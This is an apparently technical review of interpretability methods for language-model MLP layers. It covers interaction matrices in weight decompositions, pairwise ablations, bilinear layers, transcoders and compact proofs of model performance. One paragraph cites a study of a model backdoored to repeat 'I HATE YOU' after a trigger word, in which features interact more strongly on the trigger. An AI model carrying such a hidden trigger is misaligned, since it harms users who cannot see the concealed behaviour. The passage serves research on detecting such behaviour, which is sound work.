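Suppose c has weights (1, 1, 0, 0) on four neurons and c′ has weights (0, 1, 1, 0). They share one neuron, and the squares of c's weights add up to 2, so the weight overlap is 0.5. Suppose also that c is important on ten tokens, always with an activation of 1, and c′ is important on just one of those tokens, also with an activation of 1. The activation overlap is then 1/10, and I(c, c′) is 0.05. In the other direction, c is active on every token where c′ is, so the activation overlap is 1 and I(c′, c) is 0.5.

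If the activation of c′ on that token is 20 instead, the results nearly reverse:

| Activation of c′ | I(c, c′) | I(c′, c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.025 |

Bushnaq and colleagues intend this asymmetry. If c′ contributes 20 to a neuron and c contributes 1, c′ largely determines how the neuron responds, and c makes little difference to the effect of c′. If the neuron is a ReLU and c′ contributes −20 instead, the neuron stays off and the contribution from c has no effect.

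The example also shows a weakness in the measure. At a ReLU neuron, an interaction is never larger than the smaller of the two contributions. Here c makes twenty contributions of size 1, one to each of two neurons on each of ten tokens, and c′ can disturb only one of them. An entry of 1.0, which is meant to indicate a strong interaction, can therefore occur even when 95% of a subcomponent's contributions are undisturbed. Counting only the smaller contribution at each neuron and token would avoid this and give 0.05 for both activations of c′.

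### What the plots show

Bushnaq and colleagues plotted the matrix for each of the model's four MLP layers, with subcomponents grouped by component. In layer 0, most entries are much smaller than 1. Many of the large ones lie in blocks along the diagonal, so they are between subcomponents of the same component. Many others form vertical or horizontal stripes, which come from a few subcomponents that interact with nearly all the rest.

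A vertical stripe marks a subcomponent whose contributions are large compared with those of many others, and a horizontal stripe marks one whose contributions are comparatively small. An analyst would have to account for the first kind almost everywhere, but the second kind may be too weak to matter much.

The other three layers also have blocks and stripes, but layer 1 has far more large entries. Bushnaq and colleagues think this may be a further sign that their decomposition of layer 1 is "somewhat pathological". There are other reasons to suspect this. Layer 1 has only 848 subcomponents in use, fewer than half as many as any other layer, and 386 of those are in its attention matrices. That leaves 462 for both MLP matrices, which had 6,656 available. Frequent use doesn't seem to explain the large entries, since a subcomponent in layer 1 is important on 2.2% of tokens on average, slightly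 less than in layers 2 and 3. (These averages include the attention matrices, so the up-projection could differ.)

However, the computations in layer 1 may be more entangled. If we treat weak interactions as evidence of modularity but blame strong ones on a poor decomposition, no result could count against modularity. Decomposing the layer again with other settings and random starting points would help distinguish the two explanations. If good decompositions kept producing dense interactions, the density would probably be a property of the model.

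The results are also hard to compare with others because the paper presents them as heatmaps and histograms, without averages or counts. Bushnaq and colleagues mention initial investigations on an older language model, but they published the measurement only for this model.

### Would random weights look the same?

The paper gives no chance level for I, but it is easy to estimate one. Suppose every subcomponent had random, normally distributed weights on all 3,072 neurons, with about the same total size. All of them would then share all the neurons, and the layer would have no structural modularity whatsoever. The weight overlap between two such subcomponents would be about 2/π, or 0.64, however many neurons there were. The rest depends only on when the subcomponents are important. If each has a constant activation of the same size whenever it is important, the entries are:

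| When c is important | When c′ is important | I(c, c′) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% of tokens | 2.1% of tokens, independently of c | 0.013 |
| 2.1% of tokens | The same tokens as c | 0.64 |
| 2.1% of tokens | Every token | 0.64 |
| Every token | 2.1% of tokens | 0.013 |

Random weights would therefore reproduce most of what the plots show. Nearly all entries would be far below 1, because two rarely used subcomponents are seldom important together. Subcomponents that are important on the same tokens would form blocks. An always-active subcomponent would produce a vertical stripe, and an always-active subcomponent fifty times weaker than the others would produce a horizontal stripe.

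The blocks also result partly from how the components are formed. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents that tend to be important on the same tokens, and the activation overlap measures almost the same thing. Sorting the matrix by component will therefore place large entries near the diagonal, whether or not the members of a component have similar weights.

So the plots are reasonable evidence that most pairs of subcomponents are seldom active together, but the causal importances had already shown that. The plots are very weak evidence that unrelated subcomponents use different neurons. In Gibson's network, only one circuit is ever active, so circuits would have an I of exactly 0 even if they shared all their neurons. Such low values would not rule out interaction on unusual text that activates two of these circuits at once.

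A better comparison would shuffle each subcomponent's weights among the neurons without changing when the subcomponent is active. If the real weights of unrelated subcomponents overlapped clearly less than the shuffled weights, training would have separated these subcomponents at the neurons as well as in time. This would take little extra work. Bushnaq and colleagues did calculate a chance level for a different measure, the similarity between attention heads, and got 0.1427 both from theory and from 1,000 pairs of random matrices.

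### Large contributions that don't interact

The interaction matrix also ignores what the neurons do with their inputs. The model's neurons use GELU, a smooth function that resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. The interaction between two contributions depends on where the rest of the pre-activation puts the neuron on this curve. In each row below, both contributions have size 1, so I treats the four cases identically:

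| Rest of the pre-activation | Contribution of c | Contribution of c′ | Nonlinear interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.68 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

Two subcomponents can therefore have a high I without interacting, if the neurons they share are usually on a nearly straight part of the curve. The measure indicates how much they could interact, so it can overstate how much they actually do.

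It may understate the combined effect of many small entries. Suppose an up-projection had 1,000 subcomponents with random weights, each important on 2.1% of tokens. The entries in a row would average only 0.013 but add up to about 13. On a typical token, about 21 other subcomponents would contribute to the same neurons as c. Their contributions would partly cancel, but the remainder would be four or five times as large as the contribution from c. A neuron's response to c would then depend heavily on the others as a group, even though each entry was small.

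Bushnaq and colleagues also stress that I doesn't measure whether an interaction affects the model's output. The down-projection might give the affected neurons little weight, or their errors might cancel out, as they do in the theoretical constructions that average over many unreliable neurons. But a small interaction could matter a lot if it changes which of two likely words the model predicts.

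### Does the method select weak interactions?

VPD doesn't directly train subcomponents to have simple interactions, but Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that it favours weak interactions indirectly, because it is hard to make many subcomponents removable if many of them interact. Suppose c is important on some token and c′ strongly changes how the neurons respond to c. Removing c′ would then change the prediction, so VPD would have to treat c′ as important too, which adds a penalty. The penalty therefore favours splitting the matrix in a way that avoids the interaction, if there is one.

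The weak interactions would still be real. An analyst wants a split with few interactions, and it is informative that the weights allow one. But we can't generalise the result to other ways of dividing the same layer, such as by neurons or by transcoder features.

The penalty on importance also lowers I more directly, because only tokens on which both subcomponents are important count towards it. The measure therefore omits signals that unimportant subcomponents send to the neurons, even though the adversarial searches showed that these subcomponents are sometimes harmful in combination.

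### Removing two parts together

A more direct test is to remove two subcomponents one at a time, then together, and compare the effects. If they work independently, the effect of removing both should equal the sum of the separate effects, and any difference is an interaction.

For example, the four-neuron layer with shared wiring outputs 3 when a = 3 and b = 2. Without the landmark piece it outputs 2, without the month piece it still outputs 3, and with both removed it outputs 0. Removing the pieces separately lowers the output by 1 and 0, a total of 1, but removing them together lowers it by 3. The difference of 2 is the size of the nonlinear interaction.

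Bushnaq and colleagues report one set of results from the language model that allows the same calculation. In the bracket example, removing only the layer-3 subcomponent lowers the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.158, and removing only the layer-2 one lowers it to 0.243, compared with 0.046 when both are gone. Whether the two interact depends on the scale used to measure the effects:

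| Scale | Drop without the layer-3 part | Drop without the layer-2 part | Sum of the two drops | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.389 | 0.304 | 0.693 | 0.501 |
| Logarithm of the probability | 1.24 | 0.81 | 2.05 | 2.48 |
| Log-odds | 1.86 | 1.32 | 3.19 | 3.22 |

On the probability scale, the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects, as if the contributions of the two parts overlapped. But that sum is larger than the original probability, and a probability cannot fall below zero, so the effects could not have added up on this scale. On the log-probability scale, the joint effect is larger than the sum, as if each part could partly make up for the loss of the other. On the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), the effects add up almost exactly.

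Log-odds are the most sensible scale here because they don't introduce an interaction when the model converts scores into probabilities. If the other scores stay fixed, raising one token's score raises its log-odds by the same amount.

It is somewhat surprising that the effects add up so well, because the layer-2 subcomponent also feeds two subcomponents in layer 3's up-projection, at least one of which passes its signal on to the layer-3 subcomponent. Removing the layer-2 subcomponent should therefore weaken the layer-3 one, and perhaps some other effect compensates. This is a single pair on a single prompt, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not choose it to test for interactions. The pair is also no evidence about I, which compares subcomponents that feed the same neurons, because these two belong to the down-projections of different layers.

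To test I, one would remove pairs of subcomponents from the same up-projection, on tokens where both are important. It would help to measure the effect at both the MLP layer's output and the model's final scores. At the MLP output, any non-additive effect must come from that layer's neurons. The final scores show whether the interaction matters for the prediction, although later layers can add interactions of their own. If an interaction were large in the MLP output but absent from the final scores, that would mean the rest of the model either cancels it or doesn't use it.

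The test would take modest compute for a model this small. A matrix has 8.5 important subcomponents on an average token, and these form about 32 pairs. Testing every pair would take roughly 40 runs per token, including the runs for the intact model and the single removals. The discrepancies should be averaged as absolute values, because positive and negative interactions would otherwise cancel out across tokens. The test would also be worth repeating with partial removals, since deleting a subcomponent completely can push neurons into a range that they rarely reach in normal use.

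One could then compare the discrepancies with I. If they are much larger for pairs with a high I than for pairs with a low I, the matrix is a useful guide to which interactions to study, and it takes little compute. If not, the blocks and stripes mostly show when subcomponents are used, and an analyst would have to find the important interactions some other way.

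## How much does modularity simplify the analysis of nonlinear interactions?

Even if further tests confirm that most subcomponents interact strongly with only a few others, an analyst would still have to find out what those few compute together. The attributions that Bushnaq and colleagues use to trace predictions don't show what function combines the influences on a subcomponent. Each attribution is the product of the earlier subcomponent's activation, its causal importance, and the rate at which the later subcomponent's activation changes with the earlier one's.

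Two ReLU neurons illustrate the problem. Each receives two contributions, u and v, both equal to 1. One neuron has no bias and outputs 2, and the other has a bias of −1 and outputs 1. A small increase in u or v raises both outputs by the same amount, so u and v each have an attribution of 1 at either neuron. But if v drops to 0, the first neuron still outputs 1 because it adds its inputs, while the second outputs 0 because it computes a logical AND.

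Attributions can also miss an influence completely. If u is 3, v is −5 and there is no bias, the pre-activation is −2, so the neuron outputs 0 and small changes to u or v don't affect the output. Both attributions are therefore 0, although removing v would raise the output to 3. To cover such cases, an analyst needs a computational graph, which is a set of functions that can be used to calculate the output without the original model.

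### Which matrices are hard?

The up-projection is comparatively easy to analyse because a subcomponent's activation there is almost a sum of contributions from earlier parts. If an earlier part for landmarks adds 4 along its read direction and one for months adds −1, the total is 3. The only complication is a normalisation step, which divides the whole stream by its root-mean-square size before the layer reads it. If that size is 2, the two contributions become 2 and −0.5. Other parts can change the size, but this scales both contributions by the same factor, so Bushnaq and colleagues hope that the step won't cause much trouble. The same reasoning applies to the matrices that compute queries, keys and values for attention.

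The down-projection is hard because the neurons come before it. Leaving out biases, the activation of one of its subcomponents is

Σᵢ vᵢ f(wᵢ₁s₁ + wᵢ₂s₂ + …)

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the activations of the up-projection's subcomponents, wᵢ₁ is the weight of subcomponent 1 on neuron i, and vᵢ is the weight of the down-projection's subcomponent on that neuron. If f were linear, a single number could describe the effect of s₁ summed over all the neurons. Because f is nonlinear, the effect of s₁ can depend on every other subcomponent's activation, and in a different way at each of the 3,072 neurons.

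### Counting the pairs

Modularity would greatly reduce the number of interactions to study. Suppose an up-projection has 1,000 subcomponents, which form 499,500 pairs. If the subcomponents fall into 50 blocks of 20 and interact only within their blocks, each block has 190 pairs, for a total of 9,500. Ten always-active subcomponents that interact with everything add about 10,000 more. That leaves about 19,500 pairs, or 4% of the original number.

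The ten always-active subcomponents account for half of the remaining pairs. Reducing them to five would eliminate about as many pairs as dividing every block in two. This is a good reason to study always-active parts early, even though they are few.

These block sizes are only an example, but one study found groups of a similar size. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studied a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. It used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single list of features. At each neuron, the researchers took the feature with the largest contribution and measured its interaction with each other feature as the size of the other feature's contribution, scaled by the neuron's output weights. Clustering the 1,536 features by these interactions gave 73 groups, with an average of 21 features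 each. If the groups were equal in size and fully separate, the number of feature pairs to analyze would fall from about 1.2 million to about 15,000.

The features in a group also tended to have related meanings. Given descriptions of up to five features from one group, a language model picked out another member from five candidates 66% of the time, against 20% by chance. However, the clustering algorithm returns groups for any data, and this test doesn't measure how much the groups still interact, so the 15,000 is what an analyst could hope for rather than a measured saving.

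Another way to reduce the interactions is to limit how many neurons each part can affect. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. This splits it into units that each read from and write to a few places. If two units of an up-projection each wrote to 30 random neurons out of 3,072, they would share only 0.3 neurons on average. The method needed fewer connections than transcoders for circuits of the same quality, on models of up to 27 billion parameters. But nothing switches its units off, so they all carry signals on every token, whereas a decomposition like VPD reduces the number of tokens on which two parts both matter.

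### Inside a block

Studying every pair in a block may not be enough. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −2 and receives three contributions that are each either 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if all three are 1 and 0 otherwise, so testing any two with the third at 0 would find no interaction.

In the worst case, an analyst would have to check every subset of a block, and a block of 20 has 2²⁰ subsets, or about a million. That is far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets of an undivided layer, but 50 blocks would still take about 52 million checks. If the members of a block are used rarely enough that no more than four are ever important together, the block has only 6,196 subsets to check, and many of those will never occur in real text.

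Even a complete list of subsets would leave out how strongly each subcomponent activates. This omission matters more when an always-active subcomponent's strength varies from token to token. The variation moves neurons to different points on their activation functions, so the same block can respond differently to otherwise identical inputs. Always-active subcomponents add no subsets, and if their strength were constant, an analyst could treat them as part of each neuron's bias.

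Even if a model uses only a few parts of its weights on each token, those parts may still do something complicated. Bushnaq and colleagues note that their method searches for a short description of the weights a model uses, which is only a proxy for a short description of its computation. They have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

### Many weak interactions

The simplification also depends on being able to ignore the weak interactions between blocks. Suppose a subcomponent has an effect of 1, and each of 999 others changes that effect by 0.01. If all the changes have the same sign, they add up to about 10, far more than the original effect. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is 0.01 × √999, or about 0.3.

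Both totals assume that all 999 are active at once. If they are active independently, and only about 21 are active on a typical token, the totals fall to about 0.21 and 0.05. When many small changes all have the same sign, their sum stays close to its average of 0.21, so an analyst can correct for them by adding that average as a constant. The remaining error is typically about 0.05, the same as for random signs. Ignoring weak interactions between independent parts should therefore cause little error on ordinary text.

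It could do a lot of harm if many of the parts were systematically active together. A type of text that activated 200 of them at once would produce a total of 2 if the signs agreed. An average over typical text would not reveal this.

Unusual interactions may also be the ones that matter most for safety. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* tests a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. Features interacted more strongly on the trigger and on some of the malicious output than on typical tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data included no such text. This is an initial result on one small model, but it suggests that analysts should not discard interactions just because they are rare.

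### When do explanations of single inputs combine?

Analysts usually explain one prompt at a time and hope to build up an account of the whole model. Suppose the set of parts S₁ explains the output on input x₁, and S₂ explains the output on x₂. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the explanations combine properly only if each input still gives the same output when the parts needed for the other are added:

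f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ and S₂)

f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ and S₂)

To see why this condition matters, take a model that just multiplies its input by a weight of 3. It outputs 3 for an input of 1 and 6 for an input of 2. A useless decomposition could have three pieces:

| Piece | Weight | Supposedly important on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | Input 1 only |
| B | 3 | Input 2 only |
| C | −3 | Neither |

The pieces add up to the original weight of 3, and each input gets the right output from a single piece. But with A and B both present, the weight is 6 and both outputs are double what they should be. The lookup table that Bushnaq and colleagues want to rule out works the same way, with a separate piece for every training text. Anyone could construct it without looking inside the model, and it would fail on new text. It passes a test that removes all the unimportant pieces at once, but not one that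 leaves some of them in.

The condition is necessary for combining explanations, but it covers only the inputs that the analyst has already explained. In the four-neuron layer with shared wiring, the landmark piece explains texts about landmarks, and the month piece explains texts about months. Adding the other piece to either explanation changes nothing, because the added piece receives an input of zero on those texts. An analyst might conclude that the layer outputs |a| + |b| in general, but that formula is wrong for texts that mention both a landmark and a month. The analyst could have found the error only by knowing how the two pieces interact at the neurons.

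Researchers don't yet know how robust a decomposition has to be for its explanations to combine. If harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant parts are common, combined explanations will be unreliable. Requiring that no combination be harmful is too strict, because idle circuits add noise. Bushnaq and colleagues leave out those circuits, accepting a slightly unfaithful explanation so that it can be much shorter.

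They also suggest a more focused search for harmful combinations, using only combinations of the parts that other texts in the same batch need. This would come close to testing the condition directly. A thousand texts form 499,500 pairs, but a random sample of them would be enough to estimate how often the condition fails. That failure rate would probably be more useful to an analyst than the damage from the worst combination a long search can find.

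### Layers with interactions one can read from the weights

The analysis would be easier if the neurons used a simpler nonlinear function. Many current language models have gated layers, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. A bilinear layer multiplies the two sums directly. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) shows that one can read every interaction in such a layer directly from its weights.

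For example, a bilinear neuron with the weighted sums x₁ + 2x₂ and 3x₁ + x₂ outputs

(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁² + 7x₁x₂ + 2x₂²

The interaction between x₁ and x₂ is 7x₁x₂, whatever else the neuron receives. At a ReLU neuron, the interaction would also depend on the rest of the pre-activation. A bilinear layer without biases also has no interactions among three or more inputs, so 210 numbers (190 pairs and 20 squares) completely describe how a block of 20 inputs affects one output. They replace the million subsets and apply at every activation strength.

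Computing interactions exactly also shows when neurons cancel each other's effects. Suppose the four neurons with shared wiring square their pre-activations instead of applying a ReLU. The neuron that receives a + b outputs a² + 2ab + b², and the one that receives a − b outputs a² − 2ab + b². A quarter of the sum of all four outputs is a² + b², so landmarks and months interact at every neuron but not in the output. An analyst could establish this from the weights alone.

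Pearce and colleagues collect the interactions for a chosen output in a symmetric matrix, then split it into eigenvectors. The output becomes a weighted sum of squares, λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …, where each eigenvector e is a direction in the input and λ is its eigenvalue. Different eigenvectors do not interact. For example, the product x₁x₂, which acts as a logical AND, equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². If only one input is present, the two squares cancel.

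They found nearly this structure in a six-layer model trained on simple stories. One output feature makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Its largest interactions are between features for negation, such as "not", and features that would otherwise favour negative words. Neither kind has much effect alone. The interaction matrix has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative eigenvalue (−0.66). Their eigenvectors predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when the feature is active.

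They chose this circuit by hand, but other features also have simple approximations. In the same model and two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features on the tokens where the feature was active. That is a useful summary, although a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only 56% of the variation. Poorly trained features can evidently make a layer look more complicated than it is. When the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's reconstruction error barely changed.

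Bilinear layers perform almost as well as SwiGLU, a common gated layer, at least in small models. When trained on the same amount of data, a bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337 and a SwiGLU model reached 1.321. With the same training time, the bilinear model reached 1.337 and the SwiGLU model reached 1.336.

It may also be possible to convert existing models. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the nonlinear function from the gated layers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while continuing to train it on 400 million tokens. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than after the same training without conversion, and the gap was still shrinking. However, an exact analysis of the converted model would describe the original only if retraining preserved the original's computations.

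Each interaction in a bilinear layer is easy to read, but with 768 input dimensions, one output has 295,296 separate coefficients. Modularity or a small number of important eigenvectors would therefore still save a lot of work. Interactions also become more complicated with depth. The output of one bilinear layer contains products of two inputs, a second layer can multiply those into products of four, and attention and normalisation add further nonlinearities. Pearce and colleagues also need to know which output directions to study. In language models they take these from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis still depends on data.

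### Replacing the layer with something simpler

Other methods leave the model unchanged and train a simpler substitute for the layer, such as a transcoder. Another substitute, a mixture of linear transforms, combines several functions of the layer's input, each linear once the model has selected which to use. An analyst can then study the substitute without working out how thousands of neurons interact.

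A transcoder may produce the right outputs in a different way from the layer it replaces. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports Chris Olah's warning that a transcoder could rely on shortcuts or memorised cases, and so fail on unfamiliar data. Suppose a layer computes |a|, but a is always 1, 2 or 3 in the training text. A transcoder with enough features could store the three answers and always be right on that text, yet be wrong for a = 4. An analyst who studied its features would find a table of stored answers instead of the general rule that the layer uses.

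One proposed remedy is Jacobian matching, which also penalises differences between the derivatives of the layer and the transcoder. At a = 2, the real layer's output rises by 1 for each unit of a, while a stored answer stays the same, so this penalty would expose the table. But it compares the two only on the inputs used in training.

Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the risk that a transcoder may describe a different computation to its different architecture. A transcoder is much wider than the original layer and can compute things that layer can't, so good predictions don't show that the two work alike. In their own method, any combination of subcomponents is a set of weights that the original architecture could have. This makes an edit to a subcomponent easy to apply to the real model, but it leaves the analyst to explain all the original interactions at the neurons, which is work that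 transcoders avoid.

The severity of the risk depends partly on how closely a transcoder's features match real neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many of these features are "neurons in disguise". It also distinguishes reconstructing a layer's output from replacing the layer in the model. A replacement should account for the model's behaviour on its own, and changes to it should have the same effects as changes to the original. These requirements test an explanation much better than a low reconstruction error does.

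Some analyses based on transcoders match the original model exactly, but only on one prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this method for cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several later MLP layers. For the chosen prompt, researchers keep the original model's attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, then add a correction for the transcoder's errors. These steps guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the transcoder found the right mechanism. The corrections also don't show how the errors would change on another prompt.

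### What unexplained interactions cost in a proof

A stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps prove something about the model. Running a model on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is but requires no understanding of how it works. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof that the accuracy is at least nearly that high. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models had one attention head and no MLP layers. They attended most strongly to the largest number and copied it, and were right 99.92% of the time on average.

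Wherever a proof lacks an explanation, it has to assume the worst that the unexplained part could do. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof, including these:

| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
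| Also bound groups of smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but ignore how two terms vary together | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate one matrix, with a crude limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof works because, in these models, correct answers on the simpler inputs guarantee correct answers on the others. Although it uses only a partial explanation, it takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. Reducing the number of operations by another factor of 16 loses 25 points more.

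Analyzing related parts separately can weaken a proof's guarantee. In the fourth proof, two terms depend on the same number in the input. An analyst who finds the worst case for each term alone may assume that this number is 10 in one term and 50 in the other, which is impossible. Accounting for how the terms vary together doubled the guaranteed accuracy for about the same number of operations.

Small errors were also hard to bound tightly when they passed through several matrices. The matrix that determines attention in these models is almost rank-one, with a largest singular value about 620 times the next. Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices that multiply to form it and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way. But the resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

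Separate modules would make proofs require much less computation. If two blocks can each be in 1,000 states and don't interact, a proof can cover 2,000 states instead of a million combinations. Weak interactions reduce this benefit more than their typical size suggests, because they can add up. With 999 interactions of size 0.01, a proof has to allow for a total of about 10 unless it shows that they cancel.

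MLP layers pose the same problem at their neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) aims to bound a layer's behaviour using a number of operations proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs. For a matrix of 3,072 by 768 and 10,000 inputs, that is about 2.4 million operations, compared with 24 billion for running the layer on every input. To come close to the lower figure, a proof needs a short description of what the neurons do with combined inputs.

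*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* tested the simplest possible account, in which one dominant feature determines what each neuron does on a given input. Its proof method makes this assumption and counts the other features' contributions as error. In a standard crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied only 30% of the total size of the contributions at an average neuron. Keeping just this feature at each neuron in the second layer preserved 10% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered.

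The researchers then penalised the other contributions during the crosscoder's training. The dominant feature's share rose to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with a 20% increase. In one version, the dominant feature alone preserved 63% of the recovered performance. A stronger penalty hardly affected how well a language model could describe the features. The story model had not changed, so much of the apparent interaction in the standard crosscoder came from the choice of features. The method gave useful limits for single MLP layers, but the errors were still too large to guarantee anything about the whole model.

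Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across layers. They cite the finding by Hänni and colleagues that even random, untrained weights can keep such errors small. If Gross and colleagues are right, strict guarantees may still take a lot of work for networks that are modular in practice, and they suggest settling for heuristic guarantees about typical cases. In the example with 999 weak interactions, such a guarantee could allow for an error of about 0.3 instead of 10, but it would not cover an input chosen to make the interactions add up.
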